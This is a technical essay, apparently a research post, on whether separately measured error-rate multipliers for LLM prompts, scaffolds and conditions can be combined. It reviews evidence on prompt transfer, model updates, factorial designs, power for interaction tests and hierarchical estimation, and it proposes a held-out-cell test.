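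A scaffold built for one model confounds comparisons in a different way. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code, its own coding scaffold, and adjust the scaffold to suit Claude. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this could explain Claude Code's very good results on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but they can't establish this from their data. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 outperformed METR's standard scaffolds on its own tasks. The benefit of a matched scaffold therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

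Epoch AI points out a further drawback of tuning a scaffold separately for each model: it can improve the benchmark score without improving performance elsewhere. A shared scaffold avoids this but may suit some models better than others. Using one is still a reasonable way to compare models, though finding the best result a model can achieve requires trying several scaffolds.

### Prompts tuned for another model

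Prompt transfer experiments avoid some of these problems, since the same team tunes and tests every prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on other models, using 559 chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 combinations, fell in 16 (about a third) and stayed the same in 2.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found less benefit in a similar experiment with 11 models and 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Prompts optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. Models gave the same answer with these prompts as with their original ones about 90% of the time on average, so most of the prompts had little effect.

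In both results, an optimiser had fitted the prompts to a particular model, and such prompts may transfer less well than prompts that follow ordinary good practice. But the differences Eliav found between formats also varied by model, and he had not tuned the formats for any of them.

### Whether more capable models are less sensitive

Evidence is mixed on whether sensitivity falls steadily as capability rises. A steady fall would let an analyst treat multipliers from older models as upper limits. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 varied much less across prompt layouts than small open models did. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and randomness settings. Chance could explain that range, since the test has only 198 questions. On GAIA, however, Starace found that more capable Claude models were less sensitive to the scaffold on easy questions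 but not on harder ones.

In a five-day project in 2026, researchers tested 14 models of widely different capability on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. They used seven base prompts and 26 kinds of rewording, from typos to changes in tone. They found no clear relationship between capability and sensitivity to rewording, although they had expected the more capable models to be more consistent. Effects that appeared in one model or test usually did not appear in the others.

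The one exception was presenting the sycophancy questions as hypothetical, which made the models more sycophantic overall but affected the more capable ones less. Most of that trend came from a few weak Llama models. The experiment also couldn't rule out a general trend, because each test had only two or three base prompts, each rewording ran only four times, and many scores were already close to their minimum or maximum. With 26 rewordings and three tests, a few effects would likely appear by chance.

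Whether format sensitivity falls with capability also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio of error rates or as a difference between them. A format that doubles the error rate adds 20 percentage points for a model that normally fails 20% of the time, but only 2 points for one that normally fails 2% of the time.

### Three outcomes after an update

Suppose switching from prompt A to prompt B halves a model's error rate. After an update, the same switch may still roughly halve the error rate, reduce it by less, or increase it. Telling these apart requires measuring the error rate for each prompt on each release, because testing the new release with prompt B alone can't show whether prompt B is still better than prompt A.

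Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three prompts on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. One contained only the question, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third added rules such as a ban on outside common sense. These are the error rates:

| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 14% | 9% | 7% |
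| GPT-4o | 100 | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

All three outcomes appear in this table, depending on which prompts are compared:

- Compared with the question alone, step-by-step reasoning multiplied the error rate by 0.64, 0.58 and 0.61. The multiplier kept its value even though the gain in points halved.
- Compared with the question alone, the rules multiplied it by 0.50, 0.25 and 1.00. Their benefit vanished with GPT-5.
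- Compared with step-by-step reasoning, the rules multiplied it by 0.78, 0.43 and 1.65. This is the reversal that Khan calls the "Prompting Inversion".

He suggests that the rules stopped GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 read ordinary phrases too literally. In one problem, GPT-5 with the rules did not take "two times older" to mean "twice as old".

The reversal is the weakest of the three results, because it depends on GPT-4o making 3 errors with the rules and 7 with step-by-step reasoning. The loss of benefit compared with the question alone is better supported. Even the steady multiplier for step-by-step reasoning could be partly luck, because the older models made so few errors. There is also some doubt about which model Khan tested, because the identifier he gives for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, well before GPT-5's release.

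Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, provide stronger evidence. They asked successive releases to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. One prompt asked for a grade directly. The other had the model rate how well the passage answered a set of questions, and derived the grade from those ratings. The prompts stayed the same across releases, and so did the questions within each model family. The table counts any grade that differs from the human one as an error:

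| Model | Direct prompt, 2019 data | Question-based prompt, 2019 data | Multiplier for switching to questions, 2019 | Same multiplier, 2020 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.4% | 47.7% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.6% | 52.2% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59.0% | 55.8% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 48.9% | 50.7% | 1.04 | 1.03 |
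| GPT-4o Mini | 44.2% | 61.1% | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 64.4% | 54.9% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 64.9% | 55.5% | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The multiplier barely changed between the two Gemini releases. For GPT Nano it moved to about 1 over two updates, and for GPT Mini it reversed with GPT-5 and then stayed almost the same with GPT-5.4. Each pattern appears in both years' data. The multiplier also reversed between Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, going from 1.48 to 0.68 on the 2019 data. Even within the GPT Mini line, an analyst could not have inferred the effect of the GPT-5 update from that of the GPT-5.4 update.

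The reversal for GPT Mini depends on the scoring rule. By correlation with human grades, the direct prompt did better with both GPT-4o Mini (0.61 against 0.42) and GPT-5 Mini (0.56 against 0.37). The change in GPT-5 Mini may therefore be more in where it draws the line between grades than in its ability to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Yu and colleagues list overly strict readings of the relevance criteria among the causes of new errors. A developer who needs the exact grade still has a worse system after the update, but adjusting the cut-offs might recover much of the loss.

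*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports a similar shift in strictness among models reviewing submissions to a machine-learning conference. On a sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a favourable rating to 82% of those it reviewed and Opus 5.5 to 12%. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted raised Opus 4.6's share to 92%, and a much shorter system prompt lowered it to 57%. Neither change affected Opus 5.5's share.

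Removing an instruction not to inflate or deflate scores raised the share of favourable ratings for both releases, by 13 points for Opus 4.6 and 9 for Opus 5.5. The other two prompt changes make it look as if prompt effects shrank to nothing in Opus 5.5. That release had little room to become stricter, which could hide the effect of the shorter system prompt, but it had plenty of room to become more lenient. These shares are not error rates, because the conference had not yet made its decisions.

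Scaffolds can lose their value in the same way when they compensate for a weakness that a later model doesn't have. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached its context limit, and that summarising the conversation didn't solve the problem. Its engineers therefore made the scaffold clear the context and restart from written notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this example to show how a scaffold's built-in assumptions can become outdated as models improve. Restarting adds delay and cost, so it can become a net disadvantage if the next model doesn't need it.

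The effect of a scaffold can also grow from one release to the next. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse with Claude Code than with the benchmark's own scaffold, but Opus 4.5 did 36 points better with Claude Code (78% against 42%). The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the gap for Opus 4.1 is only about four tasks and may be noise. The gap for Opus 4.5 is too large to be noise, so the scaffold's effect probably did change between releases, though its direction may not have.

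### Stable averages and new errors

An update can leave a model's average score almost unchanged, or improve it, while introducing errors on questions the old model got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible warning signs of such errors, including the models' confidence in their answers, across six updates and six benchmarks. No single sign worked across all the tasks.

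*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports how the company Tursio tested its search software with newer models. Tursio had refined its prompts until every test passed with GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, 98% of the tests passed with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. The old model's perfect score was partly a result of tuning the prompts to those tests. The company also didn't compare other prompts, so the figures don't show whether a change of prompt would multiply the error rate by the same factor in each model.

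Developers often can't avoid an update by keeping the old model, because providers withdraw it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with over a dozen products that has to replace its models roughly every 12 months for this reason. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications and found failures that the software had hidden in 14 of 180 confirmed migrations. One application identified every dog as a golden retriever when its model was missing.

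### Changes without notice

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to changes in ChatGPT's behavior over time. A model hosted on a provider's computers can still change while its name stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, a hosting company, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day that version was released, but kept the old name. Results from before and after the switch therefore come from different models under the same name. Kapoor and colleagues also found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers, could by default send consecutive requests to copies of the same model that were compressed to different degrees.

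Dated model names are meant to prevent this but may not always do so. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. The effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. However, a bug in how the software handled responses could also produce eight exact zeros, and OpenAI has not confirmed an update, so this is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek case.

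The software that serves a model can also change its error rate, even when the model stays the same. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers and found that some cut answers short or returned nothing. At one provider, requests sent through OpenRouter lost the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. An analyst using that provider would have measured a multiplier of 1 for reasoning effort, whatever its real effect. Such faults were more common with newly released models, and providers tend to fix them. A multiplier measured in a model's first weeks may therefore change later without any update to the model.

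## Whether separate multipliers can be estimated

A multiplier can go out of date when a provider updates a model or repairs the software that serves it. Even if the model and the provider stay the same for long enough to measure everything, an analyst still has to work out how many numbers to estimate, how many runs that takes, and how to check that the results can safely be multiplied.

### The number of parameters

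Taking logarithms turns the multiplier formula into a sum:

log(error rate) = baseline + format + context length + distractors + tools

Each term after the baseline is the logarithm of a condition's multiplier, and it is zero when that condition is at its reference level. An interaction between two conditions adds another term, the logarithm of the interaction ratio R, which is zero if the conditions are separable.

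With four conditions at three levels each, there are 81 cells. The number of parameters depends on which interactions the analyst allows:

| Terms in the model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Baseline and one multiplier per non-reference level | 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 |
| Also all interactions between two conditions | 9 + 6 × 4 = 33 |
| Also all interactions among three conditions | 33 + 4 × 8 = 65 |
| Also the interaction of all four | 65 + 16 = 81 |

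The statistical model in the last row has as many parameters as cells, so it fits any results perfectly and predicts nothing about an untested cell. A model that allows only pairwise interactions can still be estimated from fewer than half of the cells. These counts are for a single language model. If the multipliers differ between language models, as they often do, covering five of them takes 45 parameters without interactions and 165 with all pairwise interactions.

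Real systems can have many more combinations. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) studied pipelines that search a document collection and pass the results to a language model. The pipelines have eight stages with two to five options each, which gives 30,720 possible combinations. A statistical model that includes every pairwise interaction has 232 parameters. The researchers planned 242 runs to estimate them, but dropped 63 that used a slow technique with no measurable benefit and lost 12 to time limits. The remaining 167 runs were too few to estimate all the pairwise interactions.

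### What a fractional design saves

A fractional design runs only selected cells of the full grid. Nine well-chosen cells out of the 81 are enough to estimate the nine parameters of the separable model, but that leaves none to test the model against. Even 27 cells are too few to estimate the 33 parameters of the model with pairwise interactions.

Screening experiments have this limit by design. *TCARD* (2026) tests 15 optional prompt instructions, such as assigning the model a role or asking it to check its work. Each prompt contains three of them, which makes 455 possible prompts, and the design uses 21. Those 21 results can show which instructions seem to matter most on average, but they are too few to separate the effects of the 105 possible pairs.

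The price of a fraction is aliasing, which means that the design can't tell certain effects apart. Suppose that the baseline error rate is 1%, long context has no effect, and poor format and a large tool catalogue each double the error rate. Suppose also that format and tools interact with an R of 2, so together they raise the rate to 8%. An experimenter runs four of the eight combinations:

| Combination | Error rate |
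|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% |
| Long context and poor format | 2% |
| Long context and many tools | 2% |
| Poor format and many tools | 8% |

The two combinations with long context have a geometric mean error rate of 2%, compared with 2.8% for the two without it. Long context therefore appears to multiply the error rate by 0.71, although it has no effect. The other four combinations give a multiplier of 1.41. Only the full set of eight gives the correct value of 1.

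Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, proves that when conditions have two levels, a fraction estimates the effect of interest plus or minus every effect aliased with it. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that "resolution V" designs do not alias main effects and pairwise interactions with one another, so only interactions among three or more conditions can distort them. Four two-level conditions are too few for such a fraction, because half of the grid has 8 cells, but the baseline, main effects and pairwise interactions require 11 parameters.

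With five two-level conditions, half of the grid is 16 cells, which equals the number of parameters. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses a half fraction of this size to study five changes in how developers build and train small language models. It repeats each of its 16 combinations once. The repeats measure the noise but can't separate aliased effects.

Running fewer cells doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. Chen shows that with the total number of runs fixed, a fraction gives no gain in estimated precision on average, because each cell has more runs but also counts for more in the estimate. Chen's proofs concern differences between averages, but the same cancellation occurs with the logarithms of rare error rates. A fraction does save the work of setting up cells, which matters in a factory or when someone has to build each scaffold. But a program can generate hundreds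 of prompt layouts with almost no effort, so there is little reason to accept aliasing for prompt conditions.

Chen warns that confidence intervals can miss the true value too often if researchers run the full grid, test for interactions and drop them from the analysis when the test finds none. An interaction can be large enough to distort the multipliers but too small for the test to detect.

### How many failures an interaction test needs

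When errors are rare, the precision of a measured error rate depends almost entirely on the number of failures. With k failures, the variance of the logarithm of the rate is about 1/k. The logarithm of R combines four such rates, so with k failures in each cell its variance is 4/k. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction at the 5% level, log R must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which gives

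k = 4 × (2.8 / log R)²

For R = 2, this is about 65 failures in each of the four cells. The table also applies when the combination is less harmful than expected, so an R of 0.5 requires the same number of failures as an R of 2.

| Interaction ratio R | Failures per cell | Runs per cell at a 1% error rate | Runs per cell at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 2,600 | 260,000 |
| 2 | 65 | 6,500 | 650,000 |
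| 1.5 | 190 | 19,000 | 1.9 million |
| 1.2 | 940 | 94,000 | 9.4 million |

Detecting that one condition doubles the error rate takes about 33 failures in each of two cells, or about 66 in total. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many, or about 264.

The figures are somewhat too high if the conditions raise the error rate, because the affected cells produce more failures per run. With a 1% baseline, multipliers of 2 and 3, and an R of 2, about 3,100 runs per cell are enough. A factorial design also uses each run to estimate several interactions. A 16-cell grid of four two-level conditions can estimate all six pairwise interactions with about as many total failures as a 2×2 experiment needs to estimate one, provided that each interaction is the same at every level of the other two conditions.

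At a 1% error rate, the test needs 6,500 runs in each of four cells, or 26,000 in total. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports median fees of $0.85 per task on GAIA and $3.26 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. At those prices, 26,000 runs would cost about $22,000 and $85,000, respectively. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the same test would cost about $2.2 million and $8.5 million. Short prompts cost far less, but at low error rates it is also hard to find enough different tasks. Running 165 GAIA tasks 40 times each gives 6,600 results, but these provide much less information about new tasks than results from 6,600 different tasks would.

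An analyst could get more failures by using harder tasks, then apply the estimated R to easy ones. This assumes that the conditions interact in the same way on hard and easy tasks. Starace's GAIA results give some reason to doubt that, because the effect of a scaffold depended on the difficulty level.

### Six ranking reversals in nine comparisons

Current agents fail often enough on hard benchmarks to reach these counts. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models with each of three scaffolds, running 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. Each combination of model and scaffold failed between 69 and 96 times in 200 attempts.

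The minimal scaffold appends every step to the context and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one compresses the context, offers fewer tools and retries some failures. The full scaffold also makes the agent check its work and can return the agent to an earlier state. Each upgrade changes several conditions at once, so the experiment can give a multiplier for a scaffold, but not for context length or the number of tools.

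Zhang and colleagues found that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons when the scaffold changed, and they infer that model and scaffold interact. If the multipliers were separable, the true order of the models would be the same with every scaffold. But measured orders also change by chance, especially for models as close as these.

Six is also the most reversals that this grid can produce. For any two models, either one leads with all three scaffolds, which gives no reversals, or each leads with at least one, which gives two. If the models were equally good and their order with each scaffold were random, the grid would show all six reversals 47% of the time. Some of the leads are tiny. GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 by one attempt in 200 with the minimal scaffold, and Kimi beat GPT-5.4 by one with the improved scaffold. The first run alone had only three clear reversals, because some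 models tied.

A better check is to fit separate multipliers to the nine error rates. In the best fit, the error rate for every model is 0.90 times its minimal-scaffold rate with the improved scaffold and 0.79 times that rate with the full one. The table shows the measured error rates, with the fitted ones in parentheses.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 47.5% (46.8%) | 43.5% (41.9%) | 34.5% (36.8%) |
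| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% (45.8%) | 41.5% (41.1%) | 36.5% (36.1%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.0% (47.9%) | 41.0% (42.9%) | 39.5% (37.7%) |

No cell differs from the model's prediction by more than 2.3 points. The model fits nine cells with five parameters, leaving 4 degrees of freedom. If all attempts were independent, the chi-square statistic for the misfit would be about 1.4. Chance alone would produce an average of 4, and a value above 9.5 only 5% of the time. The reversals therefore don't refute separability.

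The good fit also doesn't establish that model and scaffold don't interact. The largest departure is between GLM and Kimi when the full scaffold replaces the improved one. R there is about 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.7, so the data are compatible with both no interaction and a fairly large one. The interaction between model and scaffold was clear in Starace's experiment, which had more models and more attempts.

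Zhang and colleagues ran each cell twice, and the two runs never differ by more than one point. Measured against so little noise, the interaction is highly significant (F is about 24 on 4 and 9 degrees of freedom, and the 5% threshold is 3.6), so the pattern seems to repeat on these 100 tasks. The chi-square test instead checks whether the pattern would also appear on new tasks of the same kind, which is what a risk analyst usually needs to know.

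Runs also agree surprisingly closely for agents that can take up to 50 steps. If just ten tasks in a cell each had a 50% chance of success, two runs would typically differ by about 2 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a much larger difference on 15 customer-service tasks, where the score rose from 73% to 87% when one cell was repeated with identical settings. The true noise in Zhang and colleagues' grid may therefore be larger than its pairs of runs suggest.

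Comparing the results task by task would give a more precise test. Moving from the improved to the full scaffold lowered GLM's error rate by 9 points and Kimi's by 1.5, a difference of 7.5 points. If the results on the 100 tasks were unrelated between cells, the standard error of this difference would be about 10 points. But every cell uses the same tasks, and many are probably easy or hard for every agent. If the scaffold change affected both models' results in the same way, or affected neither, on 80 of the tasks, the standard error would fall to about 4 points.

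Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that scaffolds often matter more than models for long tasks, since the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio reflects which models and scaffolds they picked. The models were within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, while the scaffolds ranged from deliberately bare to fully equipped.

### Predicting untested combinations

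The best evidence for separability comes from Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*. They gave each model and each scaffold an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then assumed that

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

There is no interaction term. The scores were estimated from public leaderboards and used to predict the results of held-out combinations, where the model and the scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data but not together.

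They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The baseline predicts each task's average success rate, regardless of the agent. The upper reference is a model that had also seen the held-out results.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Model plus scaffold | Upper reference |
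|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

Adding the two abilities therefore closes about 80% of the gap between the baseline and the upper reference on SWE-bench Verified, and almost 90% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This success covers many more combinations than a nine-cell grid does.

It is a weak test of addition, though, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A method that predicted half the true error rate everywhere could still have a perfect score. Ge and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the abilities on held-out results from SWE-bench Verified. The sum scored 0.939. Taking only the higher of the two abilities, which implies that improving the weaker part does nothing, scored 0.937. Since two such different rules do almost equally well, the high score isn't strong evidence for either.

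In another experiment, which gives a better indication of absolute accuracy, they compared the predicted ability of 30 held-out combinations with the ability estimated from the full benchmark. The average error was 0.79 on the log-odds scale, so the predicted odds were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2. For an agent that rarely fails, the predicted error rate would be wrong by about the same factor. Testing a new agent on roughly ten random tasks gave an equally accurate estimate.

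Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption may stop holding as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. Leaderboards may also make the assumption look more accurate than it is, since people tend to submit only the combinations that work.

Ndzomga also found that absolute scores are harder to predict than rankings. He tested how well a new agent's score on a whole benchmark can be predicted from its results on some of the tasks, together with other agents' results. He measured the score predictions by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average score. With the best method for each benchmark, R² was 0.90 when he held out one agent at a time and 0.65 when he held out every agent that used a given scaffold. On Online Mind2Web it was negative. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell only from 0.95 to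 0.92, and about 90% of pairs of agents were still in the right order.

The change of scaffold may not be the main reason for the fall in R². When Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents instead, R² was even lower, at 0.54, so having fewer agents to learn from may explain part of the fall. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds, so this was a narrow test of prediction for new scaffolds. Every agent in the study had already attempted some of the tasks, so the stable rankings don't show that anyone can rank untested combinations. The rankings show that a short test often settles which of two agents is better, but such a test is less useful for finding out whether an error rate is below a safety limit.

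### Options for a risk analyst

The most dependable option is to measure the configuration that will be deployed. Eight failures are enough to estimate an error rate to within about a factor of two. At a 1% error rate, that takes 800 runs, compared with 26,000 to test whether two conditions interact by a factor of two. Measuring all 81 cells of the earlier grid this way would take about 65,000 runs. For a configuration that never fails, about 30,000 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000.

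Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, provide some support for measuring whole configurations. They estimated how well rankings on nine agent benchmarks would hold up, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed model and scaffold combinations on new tasks, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models, which should also hold with other scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the lower figures by at most 0.1, because the small number of scaffolds limits reliability. However, a direct measurement covers only one configuration, and any update can make it obsolete.

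Multipliers are easier to defend for a new cell that lies between tested cells. If an analyst has measured a system with short and long contexts, each with good and poor formats, and R is close to 1, multiplying gives a reasonable guess for a medium-length context. Going beyond the tested range is much riskier. In Levy and colleagues' study, the pipeline that did best on small document collections scored 13.7% lower than the leader on a collection of 200,000 documents, and the order had already changed at 25,000. Similarly, Eliav's format effects did not show up in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens.

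Hierarchical models offer a compromise when there are many configurations and few runs of each. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The method, called partial pooling, treats the effects in related groups as similar but not identical, and estimates from the data how much they differ. It then moves each estimate towards the group's average, and does so more strongly for estimates based on little data.

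Suppose a scaffold has doubled the error rate of a typical model, and the logarithm of its multiplier varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.3. A small test on a new model gives a multiplier of 4, with a standard error of 0.6 on the log scale. Partial pooling gives an estimate of about 2.3, because the small test gets little weight. If the standard error were 0.1, the estimate would be about 3.7. For a model without any test results, the estimate is 2, with a 95% range from 1.1 to 3.6. The range shows uncertainty that a single multiplier leaves out, and it would be wider if past models differed more.

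Luettgau and colleagues recommend this approach even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. They also show how to compare statistical models by how well each is expected to predict new data, which an analyst can use to choose between a model with interactions and one without. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that on an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a common resampling method.

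The framework's rule for equivalence is unsuitable for testing separability. Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A very small experiment produces a very wide interval, so two models can be called equivalent because there is too little data to tell them apart. Setting a margin in advance, as Gringras does, is safer.

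Pooling also can't separate the models' effects from the scaffolds' if one group of models has run only with one set of scaffolds and another group only with a different set. Hardy and colleagues point out that a hierarchical model will still produce an estimate in that case, but it comes from the prior assumptions. With only three or four models, the estimated spread between them is also very uncertain, and a new release may fall outside it.

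The remaining option is to report bounds. If an analyst multiplies two separate multipliers and gets 12%, and believes that R is between 0.5 and 2, the error rate is between 6% and 24%, which may be precise enough to act on. With four conditions there are six pairs, and if every R could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 2, the estimated error rate could be 64 times too high or too low. Such wide bounds rarely help with a decision, but they show how much the multiplier formula's estimate depends on the assumption that every R is 1.

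### A held-out-cell test

The direct way to justify multiplication is to predict a combination's error rate from the separate multipliers, then measure it. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines interactions similarly. It varies the format, persona and urgency of coding prompts across 27 cells, and subtracts the sum of the separate effects from the actual result. For multipliers, the equivalent is to divide the measured error rate by the predicted one.

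Levy and colleagues found that such predictions can be far off. The three changes that most improved search quality on their own were predicted to raise it by 46.6% together, but the pipeline that combined them raised it by 17.2%. Across 17 combinations, the improvement fell short of the prediction by 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%. Levy and colleagues suggest that the techniques fix some of the same problems, so each added technique has less left to fix. The effects came much closer to adding up on scores for whether answers stick to the retrieved documents.

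The choice of scale doesn't explain the shortfall, because treating the missing points as errors and multiplying them would still predict an improvement of about 42% or more. Selection may explain some of it. The researchers measured search quality on only 93 queries, and the largest of many measured gains are usually partly due to luck, so those gains would tend to shrink in a new test even if the effects were perfectly additive.

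A test that avoids this problem could run as follows:

1. Before collecting data, the analyst fixes the model, tasks, scoring rule and range of conditions, and chooses which combinations to hold out. These include the ones that matter most in deployment and the one with every condition at its worst level.
2. The analyst also sets a tolerance, such as a factor of 1.5 in either direction, based on how large an error the decision can stand.
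3. The analyst measures the baseline and each condition separately, and writes down the predicted error rate for every held-out combination.
4. The analyst then runs the held-out combinations and divides each measured rate by its prediction. With two conditions, this ratio is R.
5. Multiplication passes only if the 90% interval for every ratio lies entirely within the tolerance.

As in Gringras's equivalence test, too little data leads to failure. On Eliav's results for Sonnet 5, multiplying the separate multipliers would fail the test at any sensible tolerance.

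The test needs about as much data as the search for an interaction. If R is really 1, an experiment with two conditions needs about 70 failures in each of the four cells to have an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 2. With a tolerance of 1.5, it needs about 210 per cell.

Combining more conditions makes the baseline much more important. With four conditions, the prediction is

predicted error rate = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄) / p₀³

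where p₀ is the baseline error rate and the others are the rates with one condition changed. The baseline enters three times, so its variance counts nine times. With 70 failures in each cell, the 90% interval would span a factor of about 2.1 in either direction, too wide to pass with a tolerance of 2 even if the prediction were exactly right. An 80% chance of passing requires about 430 failures at the baseline and 140 in each of the other five cells. At a baseline error rate of 1%, that is 43,000 runs for the baseline alone.

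If the multipliers pass the test, an analyst can multiply them within the tested range, for that model and that mix of tasks. They need to be tested again after a model update, though a few of the most important combinations may be enough to show whether they still work. If a combination fails, the analyst can use its measured error rate instead of the product, but should expect the product to be off by a similar amount for unmeasured neighbouring combinations.
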